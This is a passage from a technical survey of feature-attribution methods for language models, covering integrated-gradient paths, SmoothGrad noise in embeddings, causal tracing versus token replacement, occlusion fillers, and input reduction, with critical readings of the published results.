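Sanyal and Ren's table is poor evidence for their reasoning, which implies that paths closer to words should give better explanations. The max-count path is closer to words than the greedy path in all nine cases, but its log-odds are worse in seven. With BERT on SST2, for example, its distance from words is almost a third smaller than the greedy path's, but it improves on the straight line by only about half as much. With RoBERTa on IMDB, both paths are much closer to words than the straight line, and both give worse explanations.

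They also calculated the correlation between word-approximation error and log-odds in each of the nine cases. A positive correlation means that smaller errors go with better scores. The mean was 0.32, but the values ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. Each correlation uses only three points, one per method, so it would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Sanyal and Ren call the relationship weak and decline to say whether it is causal.

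In another experiment, they replaced the search with a random choice of anchor from the whole vocabulary. For DistilBERT, this gave log-odds of −0.834 on IMDB and −0.474 on Rotten Tomatoes, achieving 90 and 65 per cent of the full method's gain over the straight line. They take this as a sign that staying near any word improves the explanation. However, the adjustment step probably moves most random anchors a long way. If the numbers in the word, the anchor and the baseline were independent draws from one distribution, the anchor's number would lie between the other two only a third of the time, and the adjustment would overwrite it the rest of the time. The published comparison gives no distances for the random paths, so their gain may come from something other than closeness to words, such as the uneven spacing of their points.

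Staying close to words also makes completeness harder to satisfy. Suppose we explain the step from "fine" at 0 to "great" at 2 in the $\tanh(3e)$ example and evaluate the gradient only at real words. The derivative is 3 at "fine" and 0.03 at "good", so two steps of length 1 give a total of 3.03, but the score rises by only 1.0. Adding the midpoints between the words reduces the total to 1.8, and halving the steps again reduces it to 1.4. The sum approaches 1.0 only as we add points that correspond to no word.

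The same thing happened in DistilBERT. Going from 30 to 300 points reduced the straight line's completeness error from 3.4 to 0.7 per cent but raised the bent path's from 4.9 to 11.0 per cent, because more anchors made the path longer. Sanyal and Ren brought the bent path's error down to 1.9 per cent by repeatedly inserting midpoints, though the log-odds got slightly worse.

### A different baseline reverses the result

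Enguehard repeated the comparison on the same three models and datasets, using both padding and mask tokens as baselines. The bent path did better than the straight line in 25 of 27 comparisons (nine cases on three measures) with padding, much as Sanyal and Ren had found, but the straight line did better in 26 of 27 with the mask token. He concludes that this seems to undermine the idea that discreteness is an important factor.

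The table gives comprehensiveness on SST2. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the top 20 per cent of words are deleted, and higher is better. The third row is Enguehard's own method.

| Method | DistilBERT, padding / mask | RoBERTa, padding / mask | BERT, padding / mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.251 / 0.445 | 0.227 / 0.405 | 0.235 / 0.345 |
| Bent path | 0.310 / 0.384 | 0.249 / 0.263 | 0.292 / 0.287 |
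| One word at a time | 0.466 / 0.473 | 0.398 / 0.440 | 0.393 / 0.392 |

Changing the baseline helped the straight line far more than bending the path had done. (The log-odds in the two sets of results are harder to compare. The product of gradient and input uses no baseline, yet its log-odds for BERT moved from −0.454 to −0.263, so the test itself probably changed along with the baseline.)

Closeness to words therefore explains at most a small part of the gains. A bent path seems to help with a padding baseline, but this may be because less of it lies near a poor starting point. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing paths that differ only in their distance from words, which none of these experiments does.

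### One word at a time

Enguehard sees a different fault in the straight line. Because it fades in every word at once, the sentence halfway along may mean something quite different from the original or nothing at all. His method, sequential integrated gradients, leaves the other words as they are and moves only the word being explained. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar x^i$ is the original sentence with a mask token in place of that word:

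$$\text{SIG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - \bar x^i_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar x^i + \alpha(x - \bar x^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

Here $j$ runs over the numbers in the word's embedding. Adding up their attributions gives the word's score, and dividing by the overall size of the scores puts scores from different sentences on a common scale.

The method scored best in most of the 27 mask comparisons, and unlike the straight line it hardly depended on the baseline in the SST2 results. The reason may be simpler than the formula suggests. Completeness applies to each word separately:

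$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar x^i)$$

Before scaling, a word's score is exactly the change in output when a mask token replaces it. Any path between the same two sentences gives the same total, so the points in between don't affect the score. Running the model twice produces this score without a gradient. For "New York", both words score 1 in models A and B because deleting either word changes the output from 1 to 0, so the two models' scores no longer differ.

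The word scores no longer add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full sentence and an empty one. For "New York" they add up to 2, because the model needs both words and each gets full credit.

This also makes most of the computation unnecessary. Enguehard lists computation time as the method's main drawback, because every word needs a separate path, and explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT. He shows that 10 points per path do almost as well as 50. But computing the exact totals requires running the model only once for the original text and once more for each word. The method's strong results are therefore mainly evidence for replacing words and measuring the effect. The tests also delete or replace words, which favours a method that does the same.

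In an independent test, Aghababaei and colleagues compared the sequential method with the ordinary one on their agency model, using a zero baseline for both. The sequential method was better only on comprehensiveness and only for texts of up to about ten tokens, and it took ten times as long. To save time on longer texts, they used 50 points per path for the sequential method and 300 for the ordinary one. They did not test the bent path because it was too slow and Sanyal and Ren had found no consistent improvement with RoBERTa.

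### Even spacing and paths through real data

Sinha Roy and Kundu also kept the path near words but objected to how the 2021 method picks its points. That method chooses each anchor from the previous one, so points can bunch together or end up far from both ends of the path. Their uniform version marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, looks for an anchor near each one, and then applies the same monotone adjustment. It also uses the mask token instead of padding as the baseline.

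They report better log-odds than either earlier method in every film-review test. With DistilBERT on SST2, the scores were −0.950 for the straight line, −1.229 for the 2021 method and −1.653 for theirs. The gains were small on a question-answering task, where comprehensiveness for the start of the answer rose from 0.732 to 0.742.

The SST2 comparison changes both the path and the baseline, since its figures for the straight line are identical to those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline. It therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the new path. On the same data, Enguehard's straight line with a mask baseline had a comprehensiveness of 0.445 for DistilBERT and 0.345 for BERT, compared with 0.389 and 0.293 for the uniform method. If the two tests were set up alike, the mask baseline did better with a straight line than with the uniform method's bent path.

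Sinha Roy and Kundu also measured completeness errors. The median error was 15 to 31 per cent for their method and 30 to 110 per cent for the 2021 method. Sanyal and Ren's own experiments with the 2021 method had given errors of 5 per cent or less. The difference in baseline may explain the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't discuss it. Completeness was the main reason to integrate, and at an error of 30 per cent the attributions no longer account for the output with any precision.

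Researchers have since met the same problem outside language. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) explains models whose input, a person's genetic variants, is also discrete. It argues that a straight line passes through combinations that no data support, so it routes the path through the genotypes of people in the dataset instead. It also cites a version of integrated gradients for electronic health records that keeps the straight line but moves the baseline closer to real records.

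A path for text could likewise go through real sentences. How credit is divided between words would then depend on which sentences the path visits and in what order, as it did for "New" and "York". If each leg of the path changed only one word, completeness would make that word's credit equal to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the leg, so the gradients would be unnecessary.

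## Adding random noise to an image and to a sentence

Integrated gradients averages gradients along a line from a baseline to the input. SmoothGrad averages them over random points around the input, so it needs no baseline. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced it in *SmoothGrad* (2017) to clean up saliency maps, which often highlight scattered pixels for no visible reason. A network might really rely on those pixels, but the researchers suspected that the derivative fluctuates a lot over very short distances.

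To illustrate this, they moved a photograph gradually towards a copy with so little noise that a person could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. A gradient taken at one exact point may therefore reflect an accident of that point, and an average over nearby points should be more informative:

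$$\hat M(x) = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+\epsilon_k),\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $M$ is the ordinary gradient map, and $\epsilon_k$ adds a separate random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the maps consistently more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. They judged this by eye, which shows that the maps look better but not that they are more faithful.

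With enough noisy copies, the average gradient is the gradient of a blurred version of the network. At each point, the blurred network outputs the average of the original network's outputs over the noise. Whether its gradient helps explain the original input depends on what the noisy copies are.

### Grain in a photograph

At a noise level of 10 per cent, a typical pixel value in an 8-bit image changes by about 25 levels out of 256. People see this as grain but can still recognise the picture, because the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent and mostly cancels out. The average brightness of a 10-by-10-pixel patch changes by only about 2.5 levels, or 1 per cent of the range. After rounding, the noisy copy is a valid image of the same scene.

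The exceptions are pixel values that the noise pushes below black or above white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that up to 12.6 per cent of samples are out of range, and attributes some of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to them. Setting the out-of-range values to pure black or white would make the image valid again.

### The same noise in an embedding

Now add noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 token embedding. The squares of the changes add up to about $768 \times 0.01 = 7.68$, so the length of the whole change is

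$$\lVert\epsilon\rVert \approx \sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.1\sqrt{768} \approx 2.8$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This length hardly varies, and nearly all noisy copies end up between 2.5 and 3 units from the word. None of them is a small change to the embedding as a whole, although the change to each number is small.

The noise also has no preferred direction. Its component towards any particular other token is random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the nearest other token is 2 units away. A noisy copy is closer to that token than to the original only if it has moved more than 1 unit towards it, which is ten standard deviations and has a probability of less than one in $10^{23}$. A typical copy is 2.8 units from the original token and 3.4 from the neighbour, so it has moved further than the distance between the two tokens without getting any closer to the second.

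Fifty noisy copies of a sentence give fifty gradients, all at points that don't correspond to tokens, so none is taken at an alternative sentence. Their average doesn't directly show how the model's output would change if "aunt" became "uncle".

In a photograph with 150,528 numbers, noise of 0.1 per number has a length of about 39, but the result is still a photograph, so the length of the noise is not the problem in itself. Adding noise to the embedding of "aunt", however, gives a vector that no text produces. A language model might still ignore the noise, as people ignore grain, because it changes the embedding by only about 0.1 in any single direction. Marro and colleagues found orderly behaviour between words, but this doesn't show how a model responds to random noise, because they moved along lines between related words and random noise is almost at right angles to any such line.

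### How far apart are the tokens?

The distance of 2 in this calculation is only an example, because the scale differs between models. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots the distances between tokens in five families of models. In Pythia and OPT, the distances cluster in a limited range. In Llama, OLMo and Mistral, some go down to zero, so a few tokens have almost the same embedding as another token. The calculation fails for those pairs, because even slight noise can move one token's embedding past the other's.

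One privacy technique disguises a text by adding noise to each word's vector and outputting the word nearest to the result. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, found that it almost always returned either the original word or an unrelated one, rather than the synonyms and related words one would expect. In their example, a patient's diagnosis changed from "depression" to "evanston". The 100 nearest neighbours of a word rarely appeared at any noise level.

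Asghar and colleagues trace this to the spacing of the vectors: a word's nearest neighbour is far away, and the next ones are only slightly further. Suppose a word has 100 neighbours at a distance of 2 and 50,000 other words at 2.4. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each number in the word's vector, then on average 0.04 of the neighbours and 1.6 of the other words will be closer to the noisy point than the original word is. The second figure is larger because there are so many more of the other words. Asghar and colleagues used a different noise distribution and older word vectors with up to 300 dimensions, not the token embeddings of a language model. If language models have similar spacing, rounding each noisy vector to its nearest token would not repair SmoothGrad for text, because weak noise would return the original sentence and strong noise would return nonsense.

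### What smoothing leaves unchanged

The models of "New York" show that averaging need not remove the arbitrary part of a gradient. Every model in the family $f_c(x,y) = xy + c\,xy(y-1)$ gives the same outputs on all four texts, but the plain gradient for "York" is $1+c$. At a noisy point, that derivative is $x\,(1 + c(2y-1))$. With independent noise around $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, its average is

$$1 + c$$

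whatever the noise level. Integrated gradients at least reduced the effect of $c$ by a factor of six, while SmoothGrad does not reduce it at all.

Saturation also remains unless the noise is large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. In the $\tanh(3e)$ example, noise of 0.1 raises the gradient at "great" only from 0.00007 to 0.00009. SmoothGrad can still remove rapid fluctuations in the gradient around a word, if the network has any.

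### Averaging over similar texts

Zhang and colleagues designed Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution (LAFA) to average gradients over real texts. In their motivating example, the plain gradient on a computer's product description may miss the memory size, but gradients on descriptions of similar computers may pick it up.

The method looks for texts in the dataset whose representations in one of the model's hidden layers are close to that of the input. It computes a score for every token in each of these neighbours, usually from the plain gradient. A word $w$ in the original text then receives its own score plus a bonus:

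$$\text{LAFA}(w) = m(w) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{k=1}^{T_i} m_{i,k}\;K(w, w_{i,k})$$

Here $m$ is the gradient score, $N$ is the number of neighbouring texts, $T_i$ is the length of the $i$-th neighbour, and $K$ measures how similar two words' embeddings are. The bonus is large if similar words have large gradients in similar texts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on BERT models that identify relations between people, places and things, and on a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews. For the relation datasets, NYT10 and WebNLG, the table gives the probability that a token naming one of the related things outranks another token, where 0.5 is chance. For the film reviews, SST-2, it gives the correlation with the strength of feeling people assigned to each word.

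| Method | NYT10 | WebNLG | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.949 | 0.670 | 0.441 |
| Gradient times input | 0.953 | 0.713 | 0.456 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.948 | 0.663 | 0.468 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.960 | 0.664 | 0.484 |
| LAFA | 0.958 | 0.724 | 0.494 |

SmoothGrad does fairly well here, even though it averages gradients at points that don't correspond to any token. It clearly improves on the plain gradient for film reviews and makes little difference on the other two datasets.

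LAFA's lead on the film reviews comes largely from noise, because that version smooths SmoothGrad scores rather than plain gradients. In a trial on 100 sentences, adding neighbours to the plain gradient raised the correlation from 0.457 to 0.458 at best. Switching to SmoothGrad raised it to 0.481, and adding neighbours then raised it to 0.490. The researchers took these sentences from the test set and used them to choose the method's settings. But on WebNLG, adding neighbours raised the plain gradient's score from 0.670 to 0.724 without any noise.

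These scores measure agreement with labels or with people, but the model may have used other words. Averaging gradients over neighbouring texts makes this mismatch harder to detect. If a model relies on memory size in most descriptions but ignores it in this one, LAFA may highlight it anyway. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method stays faithful because the model was trained on the same texts, but training on a text doesn't guarantee that the model treats it like its neighbours. Each gradient in the average also still describes infinitesimal moves away from a real text.

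### Limiting the noise

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, kept the noise but limited its size and dropped the gradient. Their concern was that perturbing an embedding easily takes the input out of distribution. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise vector $n$ and, for each token separately, search for the largest multiple of it that leaves the model's predicted next token unchanged.
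2. Take the smallest of these limits, $k_{\min}$, which belongs to the most sensitive token.
3. Add $k_{\min}\,n$ to each token in turn and record how far the probability of the predicted token falls. That fall is the token's score.

They repeat this with ten noise vectors. In "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", a high score for "James" means that slightly damaging its embedding makes "basketball" less likely.

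A limit that keeps the prediction unchanged doesn't guarantee that the model treats the noisy vector as normal input, because a model can give the same top answer to very strange inputs.

The next table compares four methods, with results averaged over six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The middle columns give faithfulness on three tasks, as the logarithm of the ratio of each method's result to that of random scores. For the last column, another language model tried to guess the answers to the factual prompts in the first task from only the top-scoring half of each prompt's words.

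| Method | Facts | Long-range agreement | Biographies | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 | 45% |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 20% |

Noiser scores far higher than other methods on faithfulness, but the test resembles Noiser itself. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues measure faithfulness by setting random entries of the embeddings to zero, with the number depending on each token's score. Like adding noise, this produces points that don't correspond to any token, so the test favors a method that finds which embeddings are sensitive to damage. Occlusion does better in the guessing test, which uses whole words, but that test measures which words are informative to a second model rather than the one being explained.

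Another of their experiments compared noise of different sizes. On the factual prompts, noise with no limit scored 1.09, and noise scaled to a length of about 1 scored 1.72, close to the full search's 1.81. Smaller noise evidently works better on this measure. But even the unlimited noise, whose length is about 64 in a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, scored well above the best gradient method's 0.59. So the limit explains only part of Noiser's lead over the gradient methods, and the similarity between method and test may explain some of the rest.

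### Noise as a way to erase a fact

Researchers also add noise to embeddings to find out where in a network a computation takes place. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called their technique causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching, the procedure whose results attribution patching estimates with gradients, and it uses three runs of the model:

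- A clean run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".
- A corrupted run, which adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle".
- A restored run, which keeps the noise but puts one internal activation back to its value from the clean run.

If restoring an activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation presumably carries information about the fact.

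The noise is far stronger than in SmoothGrad. Its standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings, so the noise vector is about three times as long as the distance between a typical embedding and the average one. Even so, the nearest token may not change. GPT-2 XL, the model Meng and colleagues used, has 1,600 numbers per embedding. If these numbers varied independently, two typical tokens would be about 57 standard deviations apart, and a noisy vector would have to move more than 28 standard deviations towards another token to be closer to it. The noise typically moves it only about 3 in that direction. The original word would still be the nearest token, yet the model can no longer produce the fact.

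Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs contributed at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while processing the end of its name, and reported that the results held for different kinds of noise.

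### Noise or a real word?

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" by "The Colosseum". Both methods remove the information needed for the original answer, but replacement leaves an ordinary prompt. Using 145 pairs of facts, they restored groups of five neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, as in the earlier work, but that peak did not stand out with replacement. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

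The evidence that factual recall happens at a narrow site depends partly on how researchers damage the prompt, because adding noise gave a sharper peak than replacing tokens. In some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

The two methods also identified different attention heads (units within an attention layer) when GPT-2 small completed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". With the probability of "Mary" as the measure, replacement identified one of the three heads that copy the name into the answer, and noise identified none. Noise identified one of the two heads that detect a repeated name, and replacement identified neither.

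Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the network's normal mechanism. In clean prompts, the copying heads give "Mary" 58 per cent of their attention on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads shift their attention to "John" in the same pattern. When noise is added at that position instead, they give 26 per cent to one name and 21 per cent to the other.

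This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if noise hides who gave the book, both names are reasonable answers, and a working mechanism might well divide its attention between them. Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring the output of the heads that signal which name the copying heads should avoid. This fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after a replacement but only about half of it after noise, which suggests that the noise had also disturbed other inputs to the copying heads.

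The methods may disagree partly because they measure different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden reveals components that distinguish the two people, but misses those that respond to any political leader. Noise can remove both kinds of information. A lower peak with replacement therefore doesn't prove that the peak with noise was false, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it was.

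According to the same guide, results are highly sensitive to the noise level, and the model can recover the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker than in Meng and colleagues' setting. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing effects were a very weak predictor of where researchers could successfully edit a fact. That casts doubt on using tracing to choose where to edit, but the tracing could still be accurate, since the best place to change a fact need not be where the model stores it.

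Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever possible and using noise only when no similar subject exists or the alternatives have a different number of tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still traces facts with noise, at the same setting of three standard deviations, although its models were trained throughout with a mask token that could hide the subject instead.

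## Removing words: perturbation that stays in discrete text

Zhang and Nanda's advice to replace tokens instead of adding noise also suggests a simple way to explain a text model: take a word out and see how the output changes. This is called occlusion. The score of word $x_i$ in a text $x$ is

$$r(x_i) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class we want to explain and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without the word. The method needs no derivatives and no access to the embeddings.

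Removing a word from a text does not fully specify the new input. We can either put something in the word's place or join the words on either side, and the model's score depends on which we choose. Images have the same problem, since a removed patch has to be filled with some colour.

### What goes in the gap

Harbecke gives the example of a short film review, "good film, but very glum." A classifier based on RoBERTa rates it positive with a probability of 0.98. Here are seven ways to remove "good":

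| Filler | What the model receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "film, but very glum." | The effect of a shorter and possibly ungrammatical text |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the embedding of "good" | The response to a non-token point |
| Mask token | A mask before "film" | The effect of hiding the word, if the model has learned what a mask means |
| Unknown token | A marker for a word outside the vocabulary | The effect of an unreadable word |
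| End-of-sequence token | A document boundary before "film" | The effect of starting a new document there |
| Sampled words | "nice film", "great film" and so on | How "good" compares with other likely words |
| A chosen word | "bad film, but very glum." | How "good" compares with "bad" |

Deleting "good" lowers the probability by about 0.98, and so does replacing it with the unknown token or with "bad". Replacing it with "great" lowers the probability by 0.57, with "nice" by 0.52, and with "wonderful" by only 0.05. "Good" therefore looks decisive or almost irrelevant depending on the comparison. Each score is correct, but each measures the effect of a different change.

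Some ways of removing a word change more than that word. Deletion moves every later word one position to the left, which changes their position vectors. It can also break the grammar. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that labels ungrammatical text negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves "It's a .", and the positive score falls whether or not the classifier associates "masterpiece" with positive sentiment. In a negative review, deletions would leave the prediction unchanged, so even the decisive words would seem unimportant.

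The effect of replacing a word with a special token depends on how the model was trained. RoBERTa builds its vocabulary from bytes, as GPT-2 does, so it can represent any text and ordinary training never produces an unknown token. GPT-2's only special token separates documents, and people sometimes use it as filler because the model has no mask or padding token. But GPT-2 has learned to treat the text before this token as a different document, so putting it in the middle of a sentence may remove the influence of much more than one word.

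Deletion and word replacement have one clear advantage over gradients, which is that they use only the model's outputs on sequences of ordinary tokens. The two models of "New York" agree on every text, so these methods always give them the same scores. The scores can differ if words are replaced with zero vectors or with special tokens that were absent from training.

### Averaging over likely words

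Harbecke and Alt fill the gap with words that could plausibly have been there. A language model reads the rest of the sentence and gives each possible replacement $w$ a probability. The classifier then reads the sentence with each replacement, and the method subtracts the weighted average of its outputs from the original output:

$$r(x_i) = f(x) - \sum_w p_{LM}(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

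In practice, they drew 100 replacements per word from BERT. For "glum" in "good film, but very glum.", the draws included "bad" 26 times, "short" 11 times, and "old", "thin" and "dull" 5 times each. The classifier gave the version with "bad" a positive probability of 0.003, but gave the versions with "short", "old" and "thin" a probability of about 1.

Harbecke lists only the replacements drawn at least twice, but these are enough to estimate scores of roughly 0.57 for "film", 0.50 for "glum" and 0.24 for "good". Deletion gives almost all the credit to "good". The score for "glum" is positive because several likely alternatives would have made the review negative. That is reasonable given what the method measures, but a reader who sees "glum" highlighted as evidence of a positive review could easily misunderstand it.

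The probabilities of all classes add up to one, so a word that raises the probability of one class lowers the total for the others by the same amount. With two classes, a score of 0.24 for "positive" means −0.24 for "negative". Harbecke and Alt make it an axiom, called class zero-sum, that each word's scores add up to zero across classes. They show that this conflicts with a stricter form of completeness, in which the attributions add up to the output itself.

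They compared the method with others on three tasks: MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another; SST-2, the film reviews; and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The table gives the correlation between the method's word scores and those of each alternative, averaged over sentences.

| Method | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
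| Unknown token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

So the choice of filler matters, even between methods that all remove whole words. Harbecke and Alt suggest that the low figures for gradients may come from ignoring the discreteness of text. But the correlations cannot show which method is right, and the absolute gradient is at a disadvantage because it has no negative values. The result for gradient times input is more informative. In Harbecke's thesis, it was also almost uncorrelated with deletion, at −0.05, 0.01 and 0.04 on the three tasks.

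### Words that the context gives away

BERT often suggests the word that was already there. It proposed "good" in 34 of its 100 draws, the comma in 84 and the full stop in all 100. If the language model gives the original word a probability of $q$, and $\bar f$ is the average output for all the other replacements, the formula becomes

$$r(x_i) = (1-q)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f\,\big)$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the score approaches zero no matter how much the classifier depends on the word. The full stop would score exactly zero even if the classifier had learned that every positive review ends with one. If a language model predicts "York" in "New York" 95 times in 100, the word's score would be at most 0.05, even if removing the word lowers the classifier's output from 1 to 0.

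Harbecke accepts this consequence, reasoning that a word predictable from its context adds negligible information and so deserves little credit. That makes sense if we want to know what information a word adds to the rest of the text, but not if we want to know which words the model uses in its computation. Synonyms cause a milder version of the same problem, because if most of the likely replacements mean the same as the original, the output barely changes and the word looks unimportant.

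Replacing one word at a time also misses patterns that involve several words. In "good … but … glum", any two of the words may determine the sentiment of the third.

The language model's predictions can also poorly match the texts in a task. CoLA deliberately includes ungrammatical sentences, but BERT tends to predict words that make a sentence grammatical. Given "John paid me against the book", it replaces "against" with "for" and repairs the sentence, so the output changes completely. BERT almost never makes a correct sentence ungrammatical. Among sentences that the classifier labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.9, the average word scored 0.275 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in grammatical ones. Deletion and the unknown token had the opposite bias because they damage grammatical sentences.

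People can also choose the replacements by hand. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe software from Meta that supports this. One of their prompts begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer", and the model continues with his personal interests. Changing only "Palm" would produce a city that does not exist, so they treat "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with "Seattle". The state should change too, since Seattle is not in Florida. The software can change city and state together and give them a joint score, or draw replacements from a list, such as common first names. These replacements stay close to natural text, but someone has to decide which parts of the prompt belong together and what to replace them with.

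The effect of removing a word is harder to interpret when the model generates a long answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) points out that common methods score only the direct effect of each prompt token on each generated token. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a prompt word may influence the answer mainly through that reasoning. The paper's method, tested on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, also counts these indirect effects.

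### What is left after removing the unimportant words

We can also remove words in the opposite order, starting with the least important, and the words that remain should explain the prediction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this with input reduction. They removed the word with the lowest importance score, recalculated the scores and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. To find the shortest possible result, they used a wider search that considered up to five of the lowest-scoring words at each step.

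They used three tasks: answering a question about a paragraph (SQuAD), deciding how a second sentence relates to a first (SNLI), and answering a question about an image (VQA). They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

On average, 2.3 words remained for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. "Two man is dancing on the street" became "dancing", and the model still classified it as contradicting the sentence it was paired with, though its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.71. Across each dataset, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

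For each task, Feng and colleagues then showed people 200 examples that the model had answered correctly, in full or in reduced form. The SQuAD figures measure overlap with the right answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Full text | Reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
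| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

People did much worse on four of the five rows, but hardly worse on the row where the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. In most cases, they were about as likely to prefer a randomly shortened text as one of the same length produced by input reduction.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. The models never saw a question such as "did" in training, so they never learned to be unsure about it. But the remaining words may sometimes be real evidence. When they gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81 per cent of the time. Both models may have learned the same quirks of the dataset, in which the second sentence often gives away the answer by itself. If so, we can learn something true about the model from "dancing", even though it makes no sense to people.

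The scores were also unstable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" had the highest importance score at one step and the lowest at the next, although the only change was removing the lowest-scoring word. Staying within discrete text therefore doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

Feng and colleagues ranked words by gradient times input instead of trying every deletion. They report that this ranking selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search. This is evidence that a gradient can predict the effect of deletion, at least for finding the least important word in the older networks they used. In Harbecke's RoBERTa models, the same estimate was almost uncorrelated with the effect of deletion.

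### Fragments that training never covered

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why unfamiliar fragments are a problem even when we only want to describe one trained model. If removing a word changes the model's output, the removal did cause the change. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. When the fragment is out of distribution, the output also reflects accidents such as the random starting values of its weights, so the explanation doesn't mean what people think it means.

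Their example is a BERT classifier trained to rate single words as positive or negative. To explain its rating of "good", we replace the word with a mask token and compare the two outputs. Every explanation for this classifier depends on its output for a lone mask. No training example determines that output, because masks appeared in BERT's original training but not in the training for this task. Like $c$ in the family of "New York" models, this arbitrary number changes the explanation without changing the output for any text.

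Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words: deletion, zero vectors, mask tokens, sampled replacement words, and an attention mask, which leaves the word in place but stops other positions from attending to it. They removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random from SNLI and SST-2 texts, and treated a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of less familiar input. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and attention masks. For BERT on the SST-2 film reviews, accuracy was up to 10 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Sampled words were often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

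Accuracy is an unfair measure of sampled words, so their poor result counts less against Harbecke and Alt than it seems to. Changing "glum" to "bad" produces a natural review that the classifier correctly labels negative, but the test counts this as an error because the original label was positive. Accuracy is a fairer way to compare the other four fillers, because they add no new evidence for either label.

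Hase and colleagues propose also training the classifier on fragments. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the fillers almost disappeared.

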